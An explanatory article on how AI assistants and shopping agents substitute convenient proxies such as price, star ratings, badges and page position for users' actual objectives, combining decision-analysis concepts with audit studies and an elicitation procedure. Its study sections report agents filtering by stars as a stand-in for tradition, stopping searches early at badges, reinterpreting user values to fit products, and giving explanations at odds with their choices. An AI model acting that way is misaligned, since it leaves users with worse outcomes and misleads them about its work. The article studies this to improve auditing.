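# How AI assistants substitute easily measured proxies for what users want

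## Objectives, measures and proxies

People increasingly use AI assistants to help them make choices or to act for them. An assistant that takes actions itself, such as buying, is called an agent. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) describes a rapidly growing share of consumer purchases as made through agents that search, compare and pay on the buyer's behalf. Every assistant needs some way to tell better outcomes from worse ones. Prices, star ratings and counts of completed tasks are always available, but databases have no number for a good night's sleep, so an assistant may judge the options by the numbers it has. Decision analysis, the study of how to choose well when aims conflict, had terms for the parts of this problem long before AI assistants existed.

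Suppose a parent asks an assistant to find a flat to rent. The parent wants to keep costs down, sleep undisturbed, and spend evenings with a small child who goes to bed at half past seven. The listings give the rent, the distance to the parent's office and a star rating from earlier tenants. Two flats are left on the shortlist.

| | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per month | €1,150 | €1,190 |
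| Distance to office | 3 km | 9 km |
| Star rating | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Bedroom | above a bar that closes at two | onto a closed courtyard |
| Parent gets home at | 18:50, after two buses | 18:20, by direct train |

The last two rows are not in the listings, so somebody would have to fill them in from a floor plan, a street map and a timetable. Flat A is better on everything the listings do contain. But for forty euros more a month, flat B offers quiet nights and seventy minutes with the child each evening, compared with forty minutes in flat A.

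### What the parent wants

An objective is something the user wants more or less of in a decision. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, give the example of a summer holiday, with objectives such as seeing a new part of the country, doing things outdoors and keeping costs under control. They add that other writers use words like "criteria" or "goals" for the same thing.

The parent has more than three objectives, including living near the office and living on a quiet street. The parent wants to live near the office to get home early, and wants to get home early to spend time with the child. An objective that matters only because it helps achieve another is a means objective. Time with the child matters for its own sake, so it is a fundamental objective of this decision.

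Thompson, in *Objectives Step of PrOACT*, a set of course slides for managers of natural resources, separates means from fundamental objectives by asking why an objective matters. It is a means if the answer names a further objective, and fundamental if the answer is "just because". Asking how to achieve an objective leads back down the chain, from evenings with the child to an early arrival, and from there to a fast train. Asking why enough times leads beyond the decision, to a happy childhood or a good life. *A road map for designing and implementing a biological monitoring program* quotes the rule that one should stop at the broadest objective that the available options directly influence and that the decision maker controls. A choice of flat can add half an hour to an evening but has little effect on a whole childhood, so the chain would stop at the evenings.

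The distinction matters because only fundamental objectives should decide between the options. In *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking* (2002), Carenini and Poole use the example of road safety, where reducing loss of life could be the fundamental objective and reducing drunk driving a means to it. A policy might reduce drunk driving and still save few lives. Thompson warns of the same problem in conservation, where improving a habitat may not be enough to help the species living in it. Flat A has this problem too, because it is close to the office but the parent still gets home late.

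Thompson also distinguishes objectives from targets, which are levels of performance. "Under €1,200 a month" is a target, while the objective behind it is lower cost. The difference matters when an agent searches for a flat, because it can meet the target with the first one it finds under €1,200 and stop, even if there are cheaper ones.

### Natural, constructed and proxy measures

Anyone comparing flats on an objective needs a scale. Decision analysts call this scale an attribute, though "measure" is the plainer word. Keeney (1976) explains in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* that an attribute indicates how far an option meets an objective. If the objective is to limit harm to fish, the attribute might be the number of fish killed, and a plan might score 5,000.

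A natural measure is one in general use that measures the objective directly, as euros measure cost. For the parent's evenings, it is the minutes between coming home and the child's bedtime. Nobody can count the hours slept in a flat before moving in, so for sleep the parent might use a constructed measure, a scale written for this one decision with each level described in words. The top level could be a bedroom where nothing is audible at night, the middle level traffic that a closed window shuts out, and the bottom level noise that would wake a light sleeper most nights. *Problem Structuring for Multicriteria Decision Analysis Interventions* (Franco and Montibeller, 2010) describes a constructed measure from a search for a factory site in Brazil. Its scale for the availability of skilled labour ran from plenty of workers at similar plants in the region down to having to train every new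 employee.

In computing, *Let Me Clarify* (2026) uses "soft attributes" to mean subjective properties that the data do not explicitly contain, such as the clarity of writing or the novelty of a scientific contribution. Quietness is a soft attribute in a database of flats. Someone has to construct values for such attributes before software can sort by them.

A proxy measures an objective only indirectly. The company looking for a factory site cared about getting planning permission, and its proxy was the number of months the application would take to process. In Thompson's slides, wildlife managers judge hunters' satisfaction by the number of animals taken per permit, and a teacher judges students' boredom by counting yawns. For people who fish, the slides instead suggest a five-point satisfaction scale, a constructed measure of much the same objective.

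Thompson defines a proxy as a natural measure that correlates highly with the objective without measuring it directly. By this definition, a number is a proxy only in relation to some objective. Rent is a natural measure of cost, but it becomes a proxy when an assistant takes a high rent as a sign of a quiet street. The same rent then counts against a flat on cost and in its favour on quiet. The star rating measures fairly directly how content earlier tenants were. It is a proxy for how well a light sleeper will sleep, and probably a weak one, since tenants also give stars for the kitchen and the landlord's manners.

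Keeney's 1976 paper contains an example of how a measure can be direct for one thing and a proxy for another. An analyst named Gros compared ways of placing nuclear power units on the New England coast using four "proxy attributes": monetary cost, the population within fifteen miles, the temperature of the water released after cooling, and the capacity of the site. A thermometer measures water temperature directly, but the analysis presumably used that temperature as a proxy for the effects of warm water on fish and plants. Monetary cost seems less like a proxy than something that matters in itself, at least to the utility companies among the four groups whose preferences Gros modelled.

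The choice of measure can settle a decision before anyone discusses priorities. In the additive model, one of the two forms that Keeney considers practical when there are many objectives, the value of an option is

u = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ)

where xᵢ is the option's level on measure i, uᵢ turns that level into a score from 0 to 1, and kᵢ is the weight, the number saying how much a given change on one measure counts against a change on another. Put rent, distance and stars into this formula and flat A comes first under any positive weights whatever, because it scores higher in every term. The parent could spend all evening adjusting the weights and flat B would never come out on top. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, who set out five properties that a good measure should have, complain that people typically give too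 little thought to choosing one.

Most of this vocabulary goes back to Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) starts from that book to study proxies, which people tend to overweight. Keeney and Raiffa also distinguished means from ends, though Carenini and Poole remark that they treated the implications only briefly. In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), Keeney made the distinction central and advised decision makers to work out what they value before looking at options. An example in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, from MIT Sloan Management Review, shows how naturally people do the opposite. People setting air pollution standards usually looked at parts per million of various pollutants, while the people affected would have raised health, visibility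 and jobs if asked. Carenini and Poole thought that AI research had overlooked all this, and urged researchers to treat fundamental and means objectives differently.

### Structuring a decision and pursuing a goal

An assistant can substitute a proxy in two roles, one of which is structuring a decision that the user will make. When the parent asks for help comparing flats, the assistant names the criteria and builds the table. If it takes the criteria from the fields in the listings, the parent gets a tidy comparison of rent, distance and star ratings. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* describes the general situation, in which a person receives a list of attributes but no chance to consider the fundamental objectives behind them.

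The parent still makes the choice and could object that the table has no row for noise, but there is some reason to doubt that people will notice the omission. In *The Construction of Preferences for Crux and Sentinel Product Attributes*, MacDonald, Gonzalez and Papalambros (2007) studied what shoppers do when a description leaves out the quality that matters. They call an important but hard-to-judge quality a crux attribute, and an easily judged one that people associate with it a sentinel. For instance, car buyers may seem to care a great deal about airbags when they care about surviving a crash.

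Their survey asked people to choose between paper towels, with absorbency as a crux and quilting as its likely sentinel. One group of 70 people had no information on absorbency. A second group, of 73, learned that all the towels were equally absorbent, and a third, of 74, saw absorbency vary from towel to towel. The researchers expected quilting to matter most to the first group, who would have to use it as a stand-in for absorbency, and the results supported their account. Choosing paper towels is very different from signing a lease, but a parent whose table has no row for noise may well take a high star rating as a sign of quiet.

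In the other role, the assistant pursues a goal as an agent. It searches, writes to landlords, perhaps pays a deposit, and reports that the job is done. The parent may have no table to inspect. The measure is part of the search itself, in how the agent sorts the results, which filter it applies and when it stops.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested shopping agents. In its main experiments, the user had stated no preferences on price or rating, so the agent had to decide for itself which option was best. Further experiments added a short profile of the user, for example that the user was on a tight budget or valued highly rated products. These profiles described the user's attitudes to prices, ratings and expert recommendations, but not what the user wanted the product for.

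An agent reporting on its work also has convenient measures to use. If it has written to twelve landlords and arranged three viewings, it can give those figures exactly, but they are only a proxy for whether the parent is any closer to finding a flat with quiet nights.

### When using a proxy is a failure

Using a proxy can be reasonable. The parent cannot sleep in a flat for a month before signing, so any assistant that helps with the search will have to rely on some indirect signs. The assistant fails only when it uses a proxy for convenience, without the user knowing, although a better measure was obtainable. Experiments are needed to find out how often current assistants do this, in either role, and which precautions prevent it.

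Each part of the definition excludes some cases. If the assistant writes that it found nothing about noise and ranked the flats by star rating instead, the parent knows and can decide whether that is good enough. If the building is still under construction and nobody can say how noisy the nights will be, no better measure was available. If the assistant chose distance after checking that every route into town runs at about the same speed, it had a reason other than convenience.

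"Because it is convenient" can be a claim about what the assistant would have done under other conditions, without implying a motive. Here, the claim is that the assistant would have used the arrival time if the listing had shown it next to the distance. An experimenter can test this by adding the arrival time to the listing.

"Obtainable" is a looser term, because almost any measure can be obtained with enough effort. An agent can look up a timetable in seconds, an answer from a landlord may take a day, and visiting the street at midnight takes up the parent's evening. Relying on star ratings may be a sensible way to save effort for one night in a hotel, but hardly for a two-year lease. No sharp line separates obtainable measures from unobtainable ones, but an assistant is most at fault when it could have obtained the better measure with one question or one lookup.

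The same bad flat can also result from a misunderstanding. The assistant might take "the office" to mean the wrong branch and so pursue a goal the parent never had. An assistant that substitutes a proxy may understand the parent perfectly. It can list cost, sleep and evenings with the child as what the parent cares about, and still sort the flats by stars. Asking the assistant to restate what the parent wants therefore reveals a misunderstanding but not a substituted proxy.

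The boundary is less clear when a request is underspecified, meaning that it omits preferences needed to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Such requests are common. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) points out that even an agent with no preferences of its own can go wrong, because people cannot fully articulate theirs. According to *AcCoRD* (2026), users may withhold preferences, have only partly formed them, or be unaware of them until the conversation brings them up. In the experiments of *Beyond expert users* (2026), every model scored highly when given the user's full preferences at the start, but none reached that level when it had to learn them by talking to the user.

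If the parent never mentioned sleep, an assistant that ranks by stars has not misread anything, but it could have asked what the parent wanted. If it instead assumes that the parent's objectives match the columns of the listing, it makes the same mistake one step earlier, because the available measures then determine the objectives as well.

A third way the parent could end up in flat A is that the assistant serves the seller, for example by putting a flat first because the letting agency pays for the position. *When Agents Shop for You* examines a subtler conflict that it calls preference leakage, in which information about what a buyer would be willing to pay reaches the seller without either side deliberately disclosing it. This can cost the user money even when the agent finds exactly the right product. Commissions and leaks need their own remedies, which don't change the choice of measure.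 An assistant that works only for the parent and has no stake in any sale can still put flat A at the top of the list.

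## Testing what an assistant optimises when the user has said little

If the parent typed only "find me a flat to rent", the assistant would still produce a ranking, using priorities the parent hadn't stated. An audit infers those priorities from the assistant's choices rather than asking it to explain them afterwards, because the reasons an agent writes down can be inconsistent with its actions.

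### Designing the audit

The auditor starts with a request that names what the user wants, here a flat, but states no preferences. The auditor then makes up a few hundred pages of listings, randomly varying each flat's rent, star rating and position on the page. The assistant picks one flat from each page, and the auditor uses these picks to estimate how much each of the three factors affects its choice. The auditor then repeats the test with the user's goal added to the request.

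Real listings are unsuitable for this test because their attributes are correlated. Better flats tend to cost more and have higher ratings, and a site may well list the highly rated ones first. An assistant that always picks the first result on such a site would look like one that chooses by rating. The auditor can tell the two apart by shuffling ratings and positions independently.

Some models mostly choose whichever option comes first. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 language models 3,600 hotel bookings, each in two orders, and checked for this habit before estimating anything else. Five of the models, all small and free for anyone to download, took the first hotel 88 to 100 per cent of the time, so their choices give almost no information about how they weigh price or quality. The habit is easy to miss because, as Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) point out in *A Cue's Hidden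 Price*, a bias towards the first option averages out to 50 per cent once the auditor balances the positions, and so looks like indifference.

Counting how often an agent chooses a product can hide differences between strong influences. Buecheler and colleagues added one sentence to the description of one of two matched products, for example that over 10,000 customers had chosen it, and measured how often the agent then recommended that product. In six conditions it did so at least 95 per cent of the time, which makes the conditions look equally strong. The researchers then raised the favoured product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The increase needed ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent. An auditor can use the same price scale to compare the effects of a star or a place at the top of the page.

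*Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026), which tested models on pictures of shop shelves, also fits its price term to shelves without price tags as a check, using the prices that the tags would have shown. A model cannot respond to prices that are missing from the picture, so any "price effect" on those shelves must come from something else, such as where the products stood.

Repeating the test with a stated goal would reveal a substituted proxy. If the parent adds that they sleep badly and want to be home well before the child's bedtime, stars and distance should count for less, and anything about noise or travel time should count for more. If the estimates barely change, the assistant is still using the old measures for the new goal. It may be doing so only because the listings contain nothing better, so the auditor should also add the arrival time to a random half of them and see whether the assistant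 uses it.

### Price, stars and position in a mock shop

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, ran much of this audit in ACES, a mock shop they built for the purpose. The agent gets a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and puts one in the basket. The researchers took the listings from Amazon, covering eight kinds of product from toilet paper to washing machines. They instruct the agent to choose what would suit "a typical person", for a shopper who has named no requirements.

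For each kind of product they generated 500 pages. They shuffled the eight products on every page, moved each price up or down by a random factor, usually by less than about a third, and changed the ratings and review counts at random as well. They also handed out the labels "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only X Remaining" by chance. To separate the effects they fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of how a chooser picks one option from a set:

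U = β₁·position + β₂·labels + β₃·ln(price) + β₄·rating + β₅·ln(reviews) + θ + ε

U is the attractiveness of one product on one page, and each β is the weight on the variable it multiplies. "Position" stands for four yes-or-no variables, one for the top row and one for each of the first three columns, so their weights are relative to the bottom row and the last column. The labels are also yes-or-no variables. Price enters as a logarithm, so a 10% increase has the same effect whether the price starts at $10 or $100. Rating enters in stars, and the number of reviews enters as a logarithm. θ is a separate constant for each product that captures whatever stays the same about it from page to page, such as the brand. ε is random noise.

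Writing V for U without the noise, the chance that the agent picks product j is

P(j) = exp(Vⱼ) / (exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(V₈))

so a product's chance depends on how attractive it is compared with the other seven on the page. The table has the main estimates, along with results from a simpler test in which all eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or slightly better rated.

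| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on ln(price) | −1.62 | −1.61 | −2.19 |
| Weight on rating, per star | 4.91 | 8.30 | 5.39 |
| Price rise that 0.1 more stars makes up for | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Price rise that the top row makes up for | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| Missed the only item that was 1% cheaper | 0.5% | 9.3% | 1.0% |
| Missed the only item rated 0.1 higher | 28.7% | 15.1% | 0% |

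The price rises follow from the formula. A product that gains 0.1 stars while its price is multiplied by λ stays equally attractive if β₄ × 0.1 + β₃ × ln λ = 0. For GPT-4.1 that means 0.83 = 1.61 × ln λ, so λ is about 1.67. If the agent picks a product 10 per cent of the time, 0.1 more stars would raise its share to 15.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, 20.3 with GPT-4.1 and 16.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. By the same formula, cutting its price by a tenth would raise its share only to about 12 per cent with any of the three.

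All three agents rely on the available numbers, and heavily on star ratings. The "Overall Pick" label, which is the shop's verdict and not the buyer's, offset price rises of 92, 65 and 138 per cent respectively. This looks a lot like substituting convenient measures for what the buyer cares about.

But the agents weren't good at pursuing the convenient measures either. When one of eight listings was better on a single number and the same on everything else, choosing it involved no trade-off. An agent choosing at random would miss it 87.5 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 missed the better-rated item in more than a quarter of trials, and GPT-4o missed it in 71.7 per cent. Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed an item that was 10 per cent cheaper in almost a third of trials. Newer models mostly did better, but the improvement wasn't steady, since Claude Sonnet 3.7, which came before Sonnet 4, missed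 the better-rated item in only 6.7 per cent of trials.

Allouah and colleagues also read the explanations agents gave when they failed. Some agents wrote that all the products were identical. Others noted the better item but chose another without giving a reason, wrote that they preferred the "standard" price, or attributed the lower price to a display error. One would not expect these responses from a program choosing by lowest price or highest star rating.

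The tests with identical listings also show how much the weight an assistant gives to price depends on the other differences between products. When nothing else differed, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the listing with a 10 per cent discount only 1.2 per cent of the time, but the same discount would barely change its choices among different products. An auditor therefore has to test an assistant on the kind of product in question, such as flats.

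Position had effects as large as those of the attributes. If Claude Sonnet 4 picked a product 4.5 per cent of the time in the bottom right corner, it would pick the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two. The effects persisted when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain ranked list of product data, so they did not come from how the agents read images. The effects also changed between model versions. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly disfavoured the top row, while the release that replaced it favoured that row.

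The researchers then told the models to ignore position, which made no significant difference to the position effects of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. An instruction to ignore position and prioritise price had a much larger effect. The weight on price went from −1.74 to −5.64 for Claude Sonnet 4, from −1.59 to −9.24 for GPT-4.1 and from −1.96 to −6.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the weight on ratings fell in all three. Some of the position effect remained. Users can apparently get more of what they want by asking when it has its own column, but there is no column for the quiet nights and time with a child that the parent wants.

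### When the goal has no column

In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues gave agents goals of this kind. They built six working websites modelled on Amazon, Google Flights, Yelp, Avis, Airbnb and Zillow, and set 14 tasks on them, such as buying headphones, picking a coffee shop to work from and buying a house in the Chicago area. The four agents were OpenAI's Operator and agents running on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Some requests stated a broad value, such as tradition or frugality, some stated a concrete preference, such as vegan food, and some stated neither. The researchers kept 427 valid traces (records of whole runs), of which 55 came from requests that stated neither.

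In those 55 runs, the agents took fewer steps than in the others and tended to buy cheap products. The headphones they chose were, on average, at the 9.4th percentile of price, so roughly nine in ten of the available pairs cost more. Milk averaged the 27.7th percentile and shoes the 41.8th. The agents often justified their picks as affordable or discounted. When no option was clearly better on price, they used ratings instead, with reasons such as "this product looks fine and has ratings".

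These percentiles are weak evidence. With fourteen tasks and four agents, 55 traces come to about one run per combination, so the figure for headphones is presumably based on around four purchases. A small recommender program had also sorted the items by relevance, and the agents often took an early result. Agents that chose a cheap item because it was near the top could therefore appear to prefer cheap items, a confusion that shuffling prevents.

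There are only a few runs for each stated value, but they bear more directly on substitution. One agent had to find a coffee shop for a user who valued tradition. It wrote that it should look for family-owned or long-established cafés, but then searched for coffee shops, filtered for more than four stars, took the first result and finished. In another log, the agent wrote that a traditional setting was "possibly indicated by higher ratings", although a rating has very little to do with how long a family has run a café.

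The agent could have used something other than the star filter. A DeepSeek agent with the same value searched the cafés' descriptions for signs of family ownership before it chose, so a better measure was available with some reading. A user who saw only the name of the café would not know that the agent had used stars as a proxy for tradition. These two facts make this the clearest case of substitution in the study, although the researchers offer it as an illustration and not as an estimate of how often substitution happens.

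Frugality produced a subtler case because the page did list a direct measure of it, the price. In the headphones task, agents shopping for a frugal user still went by discount badges, consistently taking the first item with one even when comparable headphones without a badge cost less. Agents could also reinterpret the user's value to fit an available product. For example, an agent that found no innovative milk might reason that organic milk was innovative.

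The researchers put discount, best-seller and popularity badges on items in six of the 14 tasks, and the assistants' searches were shorter on average in those tasks. Each round of reasoning and action counted as a step. Among the runs with a stated value, GPT-4o averaged 2.6 steps in the tasks with badges and 5.9 in the others. DeepSeek averaged 3.1 with badges and 5.4 without, and Claude averaged 3.4 and 6.4. Operator averaged 3.8 and 4.6, a difference too small to rule out chance.

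The badges appeared on the same six tasks in every run, so the difference in steps may come from the tasks rather than from badges ending the search. Buying milk, for example, takes fewer steps than renting a car with or without a badge. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for the type of task, which makes this explanation less likely. Switching badges on and off at random within a task, as Allouah and colleagues did with their labels, would be a better test. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also found that runs whose outcome matched the user's value took 1.8 more steps on average than runs that went against it. That fits the idea that agents go wrong by stopping too soon, though some values may take longer to act on.

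### Whether the defaults are wrong

Someone who asks for milk probably wants ordinary milk at an ordinary price, so an agent that buys a cheap carton has probably served them well. The same goes for an agent in ACES that considers prices and star ratings when shopping for "a typical person", since typical people consider them too. Bare requests can show which measures an assistant uses by default, but they state no goal to judge the choice against, so researchers would have to compare the default with what people want before calling it a mistake.

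*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* compares agents with 30 people who chose between the same 50 pairs of products. A lower price made people 9.4 percentage points more likely to choose a product, a higher rating 5 points, and seeing it first 4 points. Persuasive messages such as "best seller" shifted their choices by 9.9 points. Among the 17 models tested, effects of this kind reached more than 90 points.

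Part of that gap may come from averaging. If half of a group always buys the cheaper product and the other half always buys the more expensive one, price has no effect on the group's average choice, although every member cares about it. Thirty people have different priorities, while one model with one prompt is closer to a single shopper asked repeatedly. Still, the gap does show that an agent gives its many users much the same priorities unless they state their own.

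Models also weight ratings heavily when the prompt does not mention "a typical person". Kireyev told 20 models only that they were booking a hotel room in New York for one night. From their choices, he calculated how much each would add to the price of a $250 room for one extra point on the ten-point review scale. The median was $269, more than the price of the room itself. Published studies of human travellers, converted to the same terms, put the value of a point between $0 and $61. Even the lowest model figure, $68, was above that range, though the studies measured different things from Kireyev's benchmark and nobody has yet had people choose among the same hotels.

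The models had little else in common, so AI assistants can't be said to share one default. Sensitivity to price varied more than tenfold, and on identical tasks GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, averaged $393. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the full model valued a review point at $107, the Mini version at $222 and the Nano version at $500. More capable models chose more consistently but showed no common leaning towards price or quality.

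Prompting also changed the dollar value that models placed on a review point. It fell in all five models that Kireyev asked to reason before answering, and in Phi-4 Mini it fell from $1,020 to $147. Allouah and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they respond slowly, so the heavy weight on stars in ACES may partly reflect agents that answered without much thought. The direction of each model's leaning mostly held up across Kireyev's tests, but the amounts changed, so an auditor should be wary of quoting any single dollar figure.

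A model's default may have causes other than convenience. Of the 23 models that passed Kireyev's check for position bias, 11 favoured all five of the big hotel chains over comparable independent hotels, and seven still did with controls for neighbourhood. A brand name is a convenient basis for choosing, but the models may also have acquired a bias towards these brands in training.

*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), by Chen, Choi and colleagues, found that models favoured some values over others by default, even when there was no number to optimise. The researchers collected 5,728 dilemmas from advice forums on Reddit, each with two options. GPT-4o labelled every option with the value behind it, and human reviewers accepted 92 per cent of the labels in a sample. The researchers then presented the dilemmas to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash and counted how often each model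 chose one value over another when the two clashed. All three favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection, and about 92.5 per cent of choices stayed the same when the order of the options was reversed. A parent weighing a promotion against evenings at home could therefore receive slanted advice from such a model even if it was not optimising a proxy.

### People choosing for others, and models imitating people

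People who choose on someone else's behalf distort that person's priorities too, so perfect service is the wrong standard for an agent. In *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002) had 80 business students pick ski trips for an imaginary travel company. Bar charts on the screen showed throughout how much the company valued price, slope quality, snow, travel time and night life, and students earned more the better their choices matched those values. Any errors therefore came from how the students applied the values, not from ignorance of them.

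The students were too wary of bad scores. Within each attribute, they gave the step from the worst level to the middle one 39 per cent more of the weight than they should have. In a second experiment, with 60 students and values that rose unevenly from level to level, the excess was 30 per cent. The students also treated the three most important attributes as more equal than the company did. These errors differ from those in ACES, where a tenth of a star could outweigh a large difference in price.

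One of the students' errors does resemble substituting a convenient measure. In another version of the task, they had to state a value, such as a price, that would make two trips equally good. They gave the attribute they had to answer in 46 per cent too much weight in the first experiment and 23 per cent too much in the second. In the first, this happened whether they answered in dollars, minutes of waiting or points for slope quality, so money was not the cause. An agent that must report its result as a price or a score might make a similar error, but testing that would need a separate experiment.

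Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so an auditor might want a language model to play the user. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how well that works. Forty people used Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, for two tasks each, such as finding an ergonomic chair for up to $800 or an outfit for a summer wedding. The researchers then used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to build a simulated twin of each person, based on a long survey of their background, shopping habits and personality, and had the twin repeat the tasks.

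The twins agreed closely with their originals on whether to buy at all, scoring 0.9 out of 1 on F1, a common measure of agreement, but only about 2 per cent of the pairs chose the same product. Counting only completed purchases would have made the simulation look like a success. The mismatches shouldn't all count as failures, because Amazon sells many office chairs and the same person might pick another one a week later. But an auditor cannot yet use twins like these to learn which product a real user would have wanted, even with a profile far richer than most assistants will ever have.

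### Models from late 2026

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones behave differently. In its November 2026 experiments, *Seeing Like a Shopper* tested GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash. When the prompt asked for a product and did not mention prices, these models chose based on the product. Price, the most convenient number in any shop, did not determine their choice, although they had read a price on 99 to 100 per cent of shelves.

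Price mattered a great deal when the prompt was changed only to say that the shopper was on a tight budget. A 1 per cent price rise then reduced how often a product was chosen by about 2.3 per cent with Qwen3.8-Flash and 2.7 per cent with Claude Haiku 5.5, close to the average in earlier research on human shoppers. GPT-6 Luna reacted more strongly still. The older models in ACES had weights on price between −1.6 and −2.2 with no mention of a budget. For a product with a small share of the choices, these weights are nearly equivalent to the percentage changes above. The newer models showed much of this price sensitivity only when told about the budget, whereas the older ones showed it by default. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different products and displays.

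This result is encouraging about price and counts against any general claim that assistants fall back on the cheapest option. What it means for the parent is less clear, because an assistant that goes by the product could be choosing a familiar brand as easily as what the buyer needs. A tight budget is also a goal that price measures directly, like the instruction to prioritise price in ACES. The harder test for this generation of models would be a request for quiet nights, with a note on noise in a random half of the listings and a star rating in all of them.

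## Eliciting the user's objectives before naming any measure

An assistant can't look for quiet nights if the parent has only asked for a flat, so it has to find out what the parent wants, preferably before anyone mentions price, distance or star ratings. Keeney argues in MIT Sloan Management Review for putting values first, because alternatives matter only as means to what people value. The same is true of measures. An assistant that opens by asking whether price or rating matters more has already decided what the choice is about. *ParetoChat* (2026) treats defining a problem and eliciting trade-offs within it as separate tasks. The procedure below is for defining the problem.

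### The procedure

1. The user lists what they want from the decision before seeing any options or suggestions. The assistant then explains that most people miss about half of their objectives on the first try, and asks for more.
2. The assistant suggests further candidates, which the user accepts or rejects.
3. The assistant asks why each item matters, and keeps asking until the answer is an objective that matters for its own sake in this decision.
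4. The assistant moves the means objectives to a separate list.
5. The user and the assistant check what remains for gaps and for anything that counts twice.

Most of these steps follow advice that Bond, Carlson and Keeney gave in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010). Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, recommend a similar sequence for people working with AI. With the parent, it might go like this:

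| Item | Who raised it | Why it matters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent under €1,200 | Parent, at once | To keep costs down | A target; the objective is lower cost |
| Near the office | Parent, at once | To get home early and see the child | Means |
| Evenings with the child | Parent, when asked why | "Just because" | Fundamental |
| Quiet street | Parent, when asked for more | To sleep through the night | Means |
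| Undisturbed sleep | Parent, when asked why | "Just because" | Fundamental |
| Safe stairs and windows | Assistant | So that the child doesn't get hurt | Means to the child's safety, which is fundamental |
| High star rating | Assistant | "It probably means the flat is good" | A measure, not an objective |

The parent mentioned two of their fundamental objectives only when asked "why". An assistant that had stopped after the first question would have looked for a cheap flat near the office, and flat A is close to the office.

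*Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) lists two questions that the textbook writers Clemen and Reilly suggest besides "why" and "how". The first, "What do you mean by that?", breaks up a vague wish such as "a nice area". The second, "Of what more general objective is this an aspect?", groups related items such as safe stairs and safe windows.

The assistant has to ask the user these questions because it can't tell a means from an end by the wording alone. Bond and colleagues (2008) give the example of "increase my knowledge", which some students want only for a higher salary and others want for itself. A summary of Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* also notes that what is an end in one decision frame is a means in another. Living near the office could be an end in itself for somebody who loves that part of town.

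Means objectives are still useful after the fourth step because they help people think of options. An agent can use "a direct train" to decide where to search, though it should not use it to rank the flats. JPT's *Asset Management* uses an oil pipeline to show the problem with ranking options on both kinds of objective. Fewer accidents mean fewer deaths, less environmental damage and more time in operation, so an analysis that scores accidents alongside deaths and damage counts the same benefit twice.

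The distortion can be large. If cost, sleep and evenings with the child have equal weights, the evenings count for a third of the decision. If the assistant adds rows for distance to the office and train speed, and again weights all rows equally, the evenings account for three of the five rows, or 60 per cent of the weight. One of those three rows, distance, also favours the flat that gets the parent home later.

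Missing objectives are harder to find, because the user's list doesn't show what was left out. It helps if the assistant asks about each person the decision affects, and asks separately about the near and distant future. A parent thinking about this year's rent and commute may not think of schools until the assistant asks about later years.

### Why the user should go first

People are bad at listing their own objectives. In three studies from 2008, Bond and colleagues asked business students to write down everything that mattered to them in choosing an MBA programme or a summer internship. The students then saw a list of about 30 objectives, ticked those that applied to them, and marked the ones they had already written down.

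| Average per student | MBA programme | Executive MBA | Internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Already on the student's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised only on the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

The students overlooked more than half of the objectives they later called relevant, often including important ones. In the first study, 71 per cent left out at least one of their own top five objectives, and 10 per cent left out the most important one. In the second, where students ranked their objectives a week later and had less reason to favour their own ideas, the figures were 79 and 35 per cent.

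Students who were actually choosing internships missed important objectives even with a week to think and a reminder halfway through. They rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed. A plausible objective that few students had ticked, included for comparison, averaged 4.7.

Keeney saw much the same at Seagate, a maker of disc drives, which he began helping in 1995 to set out the aims of its new software business. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each. Their combined answers gave 39 specific objectives, which the group agreed represented what the company wanted. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36 per cent, and only one had named more than half.

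Ticking a box takes less thought than writing a line, so some of the ticks may only be polite agreement, though the high importance ratings make this unlikely for most of them. The students were also generous in matching their own items to the master list, which makes their lists look more complete than they were. A more serious limit, which Bond and colleagues acknowledge, is that the studies never tested whether the omissions led to worse decisions. It is still reasonable to infer that a longer list improves the choice.

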